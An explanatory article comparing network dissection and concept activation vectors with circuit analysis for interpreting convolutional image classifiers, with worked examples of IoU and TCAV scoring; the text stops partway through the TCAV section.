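# Network dissection and concept-based methods compared with circuit analysis

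## What there is to explain inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "ski resort". Since about 2012, many of the most successful classifiers have been convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure sets these weights automatically, without producing a description of what the network's intermediate steps compute. Researchers have tried to explain these steps in two main ways. Network dissection and concept activation vectors measure how well parts of a network match concepts that people have labelled, like "wheel" or "snow". Circuit analysis studies individual parts and the weights between them to try to recover the procedure the network has learned.

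### From pixels to class scores

*Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford CS231n course notes, works through the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. A photograph enters as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights (363 in total) with one added constant, the bias. The network lays a filter over a patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. Then it moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 55 positions across and 55 down, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55. The resulting 55 by 55 grid of numbers is the filter's activation map, where high values mark the places where the photograph resembles the filter's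 pattern.

A toy filter with three weights, 1, 0 and −1, shows how a weighted sum can detect something. When it slides along a row of pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2, it gives 0, 7, 7, 0, which is zero where the brightness is constant and high where it changes from bright to dark. On the reversed row it gives 0, −7, −7, 0. Networks like AlexNet then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so this filter has no activation on the reversed row and detects only edges that run from bright to dark. After training, real first-layer filters tend to detect edges at some angle or blobs of colour.

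"Unit" here means one channel of a convolutional layer, that is, one filter and the activation map it produces. The literature uses "neuron" inconsistently. In the Stanford notes, a neuron is a single cell of a map, so AlexNet's first layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons. Because all the cells of one map share one set of weights, the layer has only 34,944 parameters, whereas separate weights for every cell would require about 105.7 million. Researchers who study circuits usually call the whole channel a neuron, and below, "neuron" and "unit" mean the same thing.

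Later layers repeat the operation on activation maps instead of colours. A later filter typically covers a small window of positions across every map of the layer below. The weights from one unit to a unit in the next layer therefore form a small grid, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Circuit analysis works from these grids, in which a positive weight means that activity of the earlier unit at that position raises the later unit's activation, and a negative weight means that it lowers it.

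AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. Some are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. As the maps shrink from 55 by 55 to 6 by 6, each remaining cell depends on a larger patch of the photograph. Three fully connected layers come next. These have no spatial positions, and each value is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below. The first two layers have 4,096 values each, and the last has 1,000 class scores (also called logits), one for each category. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

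### Activations as a vector

At any one position, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer gives 256 numbers, one per unit. Written in a fixed order they form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with 256 axes, an axis for each unit. A direction in that space is a list of 256 weights *v*, and the activation along it is the weighted sum

*v* · *a* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*₂₅₆*a*₂₅₆,

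where *a* is the vector of activations. If *v* has a 1 for some unit and 0 everywhere else, the sum is just that unit's activation, so a single unit is the simplest case of a direction. Suppose instead that *v* gives 0.6 to a unit that responds to wheels and 0.8 to one that responds to car windows. The sum is then highest where both are active, and it may track cars better than either unit does alone. A layer has a limited number of units but endlessly many directions, and much of the later dispute is over which of them deserve an explanation.

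The vector can also be larger. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced concept activation vectors, flattens a whole layer into one list, with a number for every unit at every position. For AlexNet's fifth layer, that would be 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 numbers per photograph. Unlike a direction over units alone, a direction in this larger space can give the same unit different weights at the top and bottom of the picture.

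### The recurring networks and their training

Besides AlexNet, three designs come up often. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones; its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which made much deeper networks trainable. The version in most dissection experiments has 152 layers. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, splits many of its layers into parallel branches; these layers have names like mixed3b and mixed4c. It is the standard network for circuit analysis in vision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on tools for viewing hidden layers, says it uses GoogLeNet because its neurons seem "unusually semantically meaningful". Results from GoogLeNet may therefore make neurons in general seem easier to interpret than they are.

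Most of these networks learned to classify images from one of two collections, ImageNet or Places. ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs of objects and animals in 1,000 categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. Places has photographs of scenes such as kitchens, coasts and living rooms. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) lists its two common versions as Places205, with 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, with 1.6 million in 365. Researchers can train the same architecture on both collections to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. *Places* (2016), a paper on the scene database, makes this comparison with AlexNet.

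Scene networks are also useful to study because their training labels name the scene, such as "bedroom", without marking the objects in it. If a unit in such a network responds to beds, the network learned that category without labels for it, and the unit is evidence of how the network has broken down the task.

### Object detectors in scene networks

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for such units in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They used two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on the scene dataset Places205, and began with a deletion experiment on the scene network. They took a photograph the network classified correctly and removed one segment at a time, always the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network got the answer wrong. The segments left in the last correctly classified version were mostly objects.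 The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, while walls remained in 28% and windows in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores.

That suggested the network relied on objects, but it did not locate them inside. To find them, the researchers collected the 60 images that most strongly activated a given unit, cropped each to the region responsible, and showed the set to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker named the theme of the set in free words, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six kinds: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, or whole scenes. The researchers also planted three images that did not belong, to catch careless workers. A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), who later criticised the measure in *Are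 there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give the example of a unit for which 50 of the 60 images show a lamp, so its precision is 50/60, or .83.

Zhou and colleagues kept units with a precision above 75% for any kind of theme, and counted those whose theme was an object as object detectors. Around 60% of the units in each layer met the threshold. Colours and simple elements dominated the early layers, and objects became common in the late ones, more so in the scene network than in the network trained to classify objects. The scene network's last pooling layer had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each of the six tuned to a different type of lamp. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 detected no object, and the researchers left open whether these units contributed to some other kind of representation or were not fully trained.

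The number of units detecting each object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the best single clue. Training therefore seems to favour objects that help tell scenes apart, though a correlation across object classes cannot show that any particular unit affects any particular answer. Precision is also a limited measure because it covers only the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, so a unit could score .83 for lamps while barely responding to most lamps.

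In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Unit 150 of its last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although the network was trained on scene labels. Five of the scene categories concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but none is called "airplane", and their pictures do not always contain one. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not part of the network's training. A single threshold on the unit's peak activation separated the two airplane categories from all other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

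### Two answers to a problem of scale

Applying the 60-image test to all 1,376 units in AlexNet's five convolutional layers takes about 83,000 judgements of individual images. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, so it would take about 600,000, and every newly trained network needs a fresh set of judgements. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of network dissection, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) said they moved away from human evaluation because it does not scale to networks like ResNet.

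Network dissection automates the naming of units and scores how well each name fits. In the first paper on the method, Bau and colleagues at MIT pointed out that someone still has to interpret pictures of what excites a unit. So they gathered a dataset in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel, and had a program find the concept whose marked regions best overlap each unit's strongest activations. Once the dataset is labeled, the program can score any number of networks without further labeling. Kim and colleagues agree that an explanation should use concepts people already have, but they let the user choose the concept. The user supplies example pictures, sometimes as few as 30, and the method finds the direction that separates them from random pictures and tests whether moving along it raises the score for a class. They wanted people with little or no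 training in machine learning to be able to use it.

The other answer was to keep human investigators but have them study smaller parts of the network. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, deserve serious investigation, and reported spending thousands of hours on it. Their programme rests on three openly speculative claims: that understandable features are a network's basic parts, that weights join these features into circuits, and that similar ones recur across networks. The online journal Distill hosted the project, and its editors described InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons as a number "that a group effort could attack". These researchers often find a one-word label too coarse. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several GoogLeNet units for floppy ears, which differ in the droopiness and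 length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "ear" would hide these differences.

"Quantitative" and "qualitative" are at best rough names for the first and second approaches, though people often use them. Gale and colleagues classify the 60-image test as quantitative, although its numbers come entirely from people's judgements about pictures. Network dissection takes its vocabulary of concepts from human annotators. Olah and colleagues acknowledge a worry that work like theirs is "too qualitative", yet they also measure how a neuron's response changes as a curve rotates, and they set weights by hand to see whether a rebuilt detector behaves like the original.

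The approaches can be compared by their *coverage*, the share of a network that each gives some account of. Coverage can be measured by counting units, directions, connections or behaviour, and the results can differ widely. For example, a method may label every unit in a layer without explaining any of the weights.

*Rigor* here means how exactly an approach states its claims and how severely it tests them. Bau and colleagues value a score that anyone can recompute and compare across networks, while Olah and colleagues value falsifiable claims, such as a prediction of what will change if someone edits a weight. Olah and colleagues concede that this limits scope, since a claim about a circuit covers much less than one about the whole model.

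A *blind spot* is something in the network that an approach would miss even with perfect execution and unlimited time. Network dissection gives a low score to a unit that responds cleanly to a concept missing from the dataset, much as if the unit responded to nothing in particular, and its inventors acknowledge this. A test with concept activation vectors reveals nothing about concepts that no user thinks to try. Circuit analysis is more at risk from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weights between them stand for 25 connections at once, and reading those weights does not separate the connections.

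## How network dissection scores units against labelled images

Network dissection treats each unit as a detector for a single concept and scores how well its activations match regions that people have marked on photographs. Bau and colleagues define a unit's interpretability as its alignment with some concept that people can name. This definition is narrow, but it makes interpretability measurable. People can misjudge a unit if they look only at the images that activate it most, and the score helps correct this. In their extended paper, Zhou and colleagues show a weighted combination of units whose top images all look like heads, but its score over the whole dataset shows that it matches heads less closely than those images suggest.

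### The Broden dataset

The photographs come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which the researchers built by merging five earlier collections. In their conference talk, Bau and colleagues put its size at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
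| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Generated by a program |

The six rows add up to 1,376, more than the stated total. The researchers do not explain the gap, though words that appear in more than one category might account for it.

People marked individual pixels for objects, parts and materials, while scene and texture labels cover whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. To merge the five vocabularies, the researchers joined synonyms, dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. They also blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part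 has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

### From activation map to label

The program runs the finished network over every image in Broden and records each unit's activation map. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer a map has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so each unit gives about 10.7 million values over the dataset. The program then finds the threshold *T* that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed:

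P(*a* > *T*) = 0.005,

where *a* is the unit's activation at a position drawn from anywhere in the dataset. For this layer that leaves about 53,500 positions. Every unit has its own threshold, so a unit with weak activations overall competes on equal terms with a strong one.

A 13 by 13 map is much coarser than the labels, so the program enlarges it to the size of the label grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between known values with a smooth gradient. Suppose two neighbouring cells have activations of 10 and 2 and their centres lie four pixels apart. The pixels from one centre to the other get 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. With a threshold of 5, only the first three fall inside the unit's region. Applying the threshold to the whole enlarged map gives a binary mask *M*(*x*), the set of pixels in image *x* where the unit is strongly active.

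The program compares this mask with *L*(*x*), the set of pixels that carry the label for a given concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|,

where the bars mean "number of pixels in". The top line counts pixels in both sets, and the bottom line counts pixels in at least one.

Here is a toy photograph of 6 by 6 pixels, scored for the concept "lamp". L marks pixels labelled "lamp" that are outside the unit's mask, U marks pixels in the mask that are not labelled "lamp", and B marks pixels that are both labelled "lamp" and in the mask.

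```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  L  B  B  U  .
.  L  B  B  U  .
.  L  B  B  U  .
.  L  L  L  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

In one image, the lamp covers 12 pixels and the unit's activation mask covers 9. They share 6, so the union is 12 + 9 − 6 = 15, and the intersection over union (IoU) for this image alone is 6/15 = 0.40. A second image contains a lamp of 8 pixels that the unit misses entirely, which adds 0 to the intersection and 8 to the union. A third has labelled objects but no lamp, and the unit is active on 4 pixels of a vase, which adds 0 to the intersection and 4 to the union. The score over the three images is 6/(15 + 8 + 4) = 6/27, or about 0.22. Missed lamps and false activations both lower the score, so a close match in a few images is not enough to make it high.

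A fourth image, a close-up from the texture collection, has no object labels. If the unit is active there, the program has no label to check whether that part of the image shows a lamp. It therefore computes each sum only over images with at least one label from the concept's category, which excludes this image.

The program repeats the calculation for every pair of unit and concept, which gives about 1.6 million scores for AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional units. A unit counts as a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest score. If the toy unit also scored 0.06 for "table", it would still count only as a lamp detector. The summary figure for a layer is its number of *unique detectors*, the different concepts that at least one unit detects. A layer with three lamp units, two bed units and five units below the cutoff has five detectors but only two unique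 ones.

The procedure does not train a second model on the concept labels, so a high score reflects the network itself. It also takes little compute. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code, takes about 20 minutes for an 18-layer ResNet and two hours for DenseNet-161, a much larger network.

### Why 0.5% and 0.04

The 0.5% threshold sets how much of a unit's activity counts, and Zhou and colleagues varied it to see how the labels changed. A tighter threshold missed some objects, while a looser one tended to give units general labels such as colours and textures. For example, at loose thresholds, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both matched "brown" best, although their strongest activations were quite different.

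Part of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose brown covers 20% of the pixels in the dataset. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies wholly inside the brown areas can score at most 0.005/0.20 = 0.025, which is below the cutoff. If the mask covers 4% of the pixels, the maximum score rises to 0.20. A tight threshold therefore favours concepts that occupy small regions. This is useful for finding objects such as lamps and horses, but it hides a unit's weaker and broader responses.

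Units that score above the 0.04 cutoff count as detectors. This cutoff is low, since a unit can pass it even when most of its mask and most of the labelled region do not overlap. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of networks stable. That stability matters because the method is strongest at comparing networks.

### What changes when the network changes

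Someone who studies a single network cannot tell whether its lamp unit comes from the training photographs, the architecture, the training task or luck in the initial weights. Because network dissection scores every network the same way, researchers can change one of these factors and count the detectors again. Bau and colleagues did this for more than twenty networks, usually in the last convolutional layer, where most object detectors appear.

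By number of unique detectors, they ranked ResNet first, then VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Both papers plot these counts without printing most of them, but Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give exact figures for object detectors in two of the networks:

| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
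|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet's lead is partly due to its size. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, compared with 256 in AlexNet. When the networks are trained on Places, about nine units detect each object that ResNet covers, compared with two in AlexNet. AlexNet detects about 16 different objects per hundred units, and ResNet about four. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their count may favour large networks, and VGG came first when they divided unique detectors by the number of units. They still prefer the raw count as a measure of how diverse a network's concepts are, which is reasonable as long as readers don't take it as the chance that a given unit is interpretable.

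To test the effect of size more directly, the researchers widened AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers and connected the average of each activation map straight to the class scores. After training on Places365, the modified network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one, but the widened layer had many more detectors, including unique ones. This gain may not come entirely from width, because the fully connected layers were removed at the same time. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, produced no significant increase in unique concepts. Either AlexNet cannot separate any more concepts, or classifying scenes does not require more. The levelling off also suggests that width is not the whole reason for ResNet's lead.

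Bau and colleagues suggested that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability, but later work gives little reason to extend that to bigger models in general. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models by showing people images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asking which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made individual units easier to understand. Both results can be right, because this test measures how well people can predict a unit's activation, while dissection counts matches between units and a vocabulary of labelled concepts.

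#### Photographs and training tasks

The effect of the training photographs is clearer when the architecture is held fixed. Training on Places produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. For objects, the table shows 40 against 21 in AlexNet and 84 against 75 in ResNet. The researchers' explanation is that a scene contains many objects, so a network that must recognise scenes benefits from detecting them. ResNet had fewer object units in total with Places (774) than with ImageNet (858), so the advantage of Places there was in variety. The most common detectors also differed. Dog detectors were the most common in both ImageNet networks, as one might expect from a collection with so many breeds. With Places, the most common were water detectors in AlexNet and airplane detectors in ResNet.

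The same method can compare training tasks. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label images. Bau and colleagues dissected ten AlexNet-style networks trained on tasks of this kind, such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in place, adding colour to grey photographs, or predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. They report on the project page that none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors.

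The detectors in each network fit its task fairly well. The colouring network, which takes grey images as input, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had units for cars (IoU 0.063) and heads (0.061), which are both useful for predicting what a scene sounds like. These explanations were made after the fact, but they support the researchers' hypothesis that units come to represent whatever the task requires. Zhou and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet to help write captions, and many object detectors emerged, so such detectors can form without training on a fixed list of categories.

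*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly similar results using different tools. The study tested six vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Features were extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. People then clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the supervised network scored 86. The four foundation models of the same size, two self-supervised and two trained on images paired with text, scored between 71 and 79.7. Better performance on standard vision tasks did not predict a better score. Labelled training seems to produce more readable features in both older and newer networks, though the newer models differ from the old self-supervised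 ones in almost everything else.

#### Training conditions

Bau and colleagues retrained one AlexNet, originally trained on Places205, with small changes. Three repeats from new random weights reached nearly the same accuracy, 50.0%, and similar numbers of detectors. These repeats show roughly how much the count varies by chance, which provides a baseline for the other comparisons.

One variant omitted dropout, which switches off random values during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Its accuracy was 49.2%, and it had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Another variant added batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training to keep them in a steady range. It was the most accurate, at 50.5%, but had far fewer detectors, a loss that comparing accuracy alone would not reveal.

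The researchers guess that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, which spreads concepts over combinations of units. They had found that randomly rotating a layer removes 80% of its unique detectors even when the network's answers stay the same. They did not test their guess about batch normalization. ResNet uses the technique throughout and still topped their ranking, so other features of a design can evidently outweigh whatever effect it has on AlexNet.

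Dissection can also track how a network's units change during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed concept, including one that Zhou and colleagues describe as detecting roads before it detected cars. When they continued training an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. One of the others switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 still preferred a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours, so retrained units often seem to reuse an old visual pattern for a new purpose.

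The researchers also asked whether networks with more object detectors are more useful. They trained a simple classifier on each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions, such as gardening, in photographs. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of unique object detectors, but the most accurate network, the ImageNet ResNet, had fewer of them than the Places ResNet. How well the concepts suit the task probably matters as well as how many there are.

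Other researchers have since used the count of unique detectors as a benchmark for their own methods. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) introduces a training method that makes a layer's filters less redundant, and reports more unique detectors at every layer examined than in a plain 34-layer ResNet. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses the same cutoff of 0.04 to test learned directions instead of single units. Of 512 directions in an 18-layer ResNet, 407 passed the cutoff and covered 269 concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects.

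### The 2020 version

Relying on Broden limits the method to one set of labelled pictures. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues replaced its labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that predicts which concept each pixel belongs to. This let them dissect a network on any photographs, such as the Places365 validation images, and score networks that generate pictures, for which no human labels exist. They also counted the top 1% of positions as active, up from 0.5%, and kept the IoU cutoff at 4%.

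The vocabulary grew to 1,825 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials and colours, but no longer includes scenes or textures. The growth is smaller than it looks because 1,340 of the 1,452 parts are top, bottom, left and right halves that the researchers added for each of the 335 object classes the model can detect.

The 2020 version uses labels from a segmentation model, which can be wrong. Measured against human labels, the model's mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's low score may therefore result from errors in the unit, the segmentation model, or both.

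The researchers applied the new version to the VGG-16 scene classifier. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units in conv5_1, two layers earlier, matched only 28 objects but 25 parts. As in AlexNet, object detectors are most common near the end of the network.

ImageNet provides a second check on the label of unit 150, the airplane unit in conv5_3. In scene photographs, the unit's IoU with the segmentation model's airplanes is 9.0%, about twice the cutoff but still a modest overlap. The ImageNet test counted a picture as an airplane if the unit's activation exceeded 23.4 anywhere in it. This test is easier because the unit only has to detect whether a picture contains an airplane, not which pixels belong to it. The unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% is the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything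 else, so the rarity of airplanes does not inflate it. ImageNet's labels do not depend on the segmentation model, so the agreement is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes in general. Finding out whether the network relies on the unit requires ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero.

### Concepts outside the vocabulary

No version of the method can identify concepts missing from the labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "the corner of a room", which is hard to name and does not appear in Broden. If corners overlapped with some labelled concept, the method could give a perfect corner detector the wrong name. A unit can also be too specific to match a label. One that responds only to the leg of a wooden stool would cover a small fraction of the pixels labelled "chair" and might fall below the cutoff, even though a person could describe it easily. Because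 the program scores units one at a time, it also misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

Bau and colleagues planned to add more concepts to Broden, which would reduce but not remove the first two problems. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) instead uses an automatic score based on the visual similarity between images that activate a unit. The score correlates well with human judgements of how interpretable units are. It needs no list of concepts, so a clean detector of room corners could score highly, but the score does not show what the unit detects.

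## How a concept activation vector tests a class against a chosen concept

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept the user has chosen. The method tests whether a class score rises along that direction, for example whether a network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations become more "striped". Kim and colleagues call the full procedure testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Network dissection instead starts with a unit and looks for a concept to match it.

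"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" argues for the method largely on the grounds that users can choose their own concepts. The concept need not appear in Broden or among the network's training labels, so someone who suspects that a network associates aprons with women can collect pictures of women and test for it. The network needs no retraining, and the result is one number for a whole class. A common alternative at the time was the saliency map, which shows which pixels in a photograph most affected a score. Each map covers a single photograph, so a user who wants to know whether ears matter for "cat" has to look through many maps and form an impression.

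### From example pictures to a direction

The user supplies one set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and one set of random photographs. The program runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's side.

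Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, with random photographs clustered around (1, 1) and striped ones around (4, 5). If both clusters are round and equally wide, the best boundary runs midway between their centres, at right angles to the line that joins them. The CAV is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped cluster, in the direction (4 − 1, 5 − 1) = (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

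The classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows whether a flat boundary can separate the concept from other examples in that layer. In GoogLeNet, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers, consistent with where dissection finds object detectors. Kim and colleagues also used their vectors to sort pictures. A vector for "CEO" ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, and one for "model women" ranked women in neckties highest among pictures of neckties. Sorting can expose a bias in the example pictures, but it also shows that a vector can capture more than its label suggests.

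### From a direction to a score

Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, and let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for one class. The class's sensitivity to the concept, for that image, is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, as ε → 0.

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the layer. *S*(*x*) is positive if a tiny step along the CAV raises the class score, and negative if it lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

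TCAV = (number of images in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in the class).

To continue the example, suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as

*h*(*a*) = 2 max(0, *a*₁ − 1) − max(0, *a*₂ − 2).

The first term has a slope of 2 where *a*₁ is above 1, and the second a slope of −1 where *a*₂ is above 2. Elsewhere they are flat. Three zebra photographs then give:

| Image | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
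|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | Yes |
| B | (2, 4) | (2, −1) | 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |
| C | (0.5, 3) | (0, −1) | −0.8 | No |

Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3, or about 0.67. Moving image B's activations 0.1 along the CAV, from (2, 4) to (2.06, 4.08), raises its zebra score from 0 to 0.04. That increase equals 0.1 × 0.4, which confirms the figure of 0.4 for image B.

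Images A and B count equally, although A is three times as sensitive. A TCAV score of 1 therefore means the concept raises the class score for every image, perhaps only slightly. The TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1 only if the gradient differs between images. If the zebra score were simply 2*a*₁ − *a*₂, the gradient would be (2, −1) everywhere, every sensitivity would be 0.4, and the TCAV score would be exactly 1. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave out layers with no non-linear step after them because a single CAV there can only score 0 or 1.

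### The significance test

A classifier produces a vector for any two sets of pictures, even random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time, and calculate a TCAV score for each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. A Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for multiple tests. In GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at the layer mixed4a but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

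Nicolson and colleagues use a slightly different baseline. They train vectors to separate one random set from another, then compare the concept's scores with the scores of these random vectors. The random vectors' average score is often very close to 0.5, but it is safer to measure it than to assume that value.

The test is fairly easy to pass. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 passes easily despite being almost neutral. The test also cannot detect bias in the concept pictures, because every run uses the same ones and changes only the random photographs. If all the striped examples happen to show animals, every run will repeat that bias.

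### Results with known and unknown answers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3. The concept "red" mattered for the fire engine class, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The "female" concept was highly relevant to aprons, and a concept defined by pictures of people of one race was highly relevant to ping-pong balls, although neither network had training labels for gender or race. For dumbbells, arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. Researchers had already seen an arm in an image optimized to activate a dumbbell neuron.

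Many of these tests used relative CAVs, where the comparison set contains related concepts instead of random photographs. A classifier that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones gives a direction for "striped rather than dotted or meshed". Relative CAVs are useful because related concepts often have similar vectors.

Most of these results matched what people already believed or suspected about the networks. This is encouraging, but a method that only reflected its users' expectations would have matched them too. A controlled experiment with captions is a better test because the researchers could check what each network had learned.

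#### The caption experiment

The training set had three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and every picture had a caption written on it. Without noise, the caption always named the class. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit". Kim and colleagues trained four networks at different noise levels, and each could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

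They then made one CAV from pictures of the object and another from captions, with all other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, even when the caption was perfectly reliable, and the object's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score both rose with the noise level. This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, at least when the concepts are as different as an object and a caption.

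The researchers also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They showed 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise, made by two methods. The workers rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

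The workers saw no TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would do better with them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a different kind of concept-based explanation, which predicts the class from a weighted list of concepts. With eight concepts, people correctly picked the network's answer out of four classes 64.8% of the time. With only example pictures of each class, they were right 60.0% of the time and answered faster, so concepts people can name are evidently not enough to make a network easy to predict.

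#### The retinopathy case

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores, and a sign irrelevant to the diagnosis had a low one.

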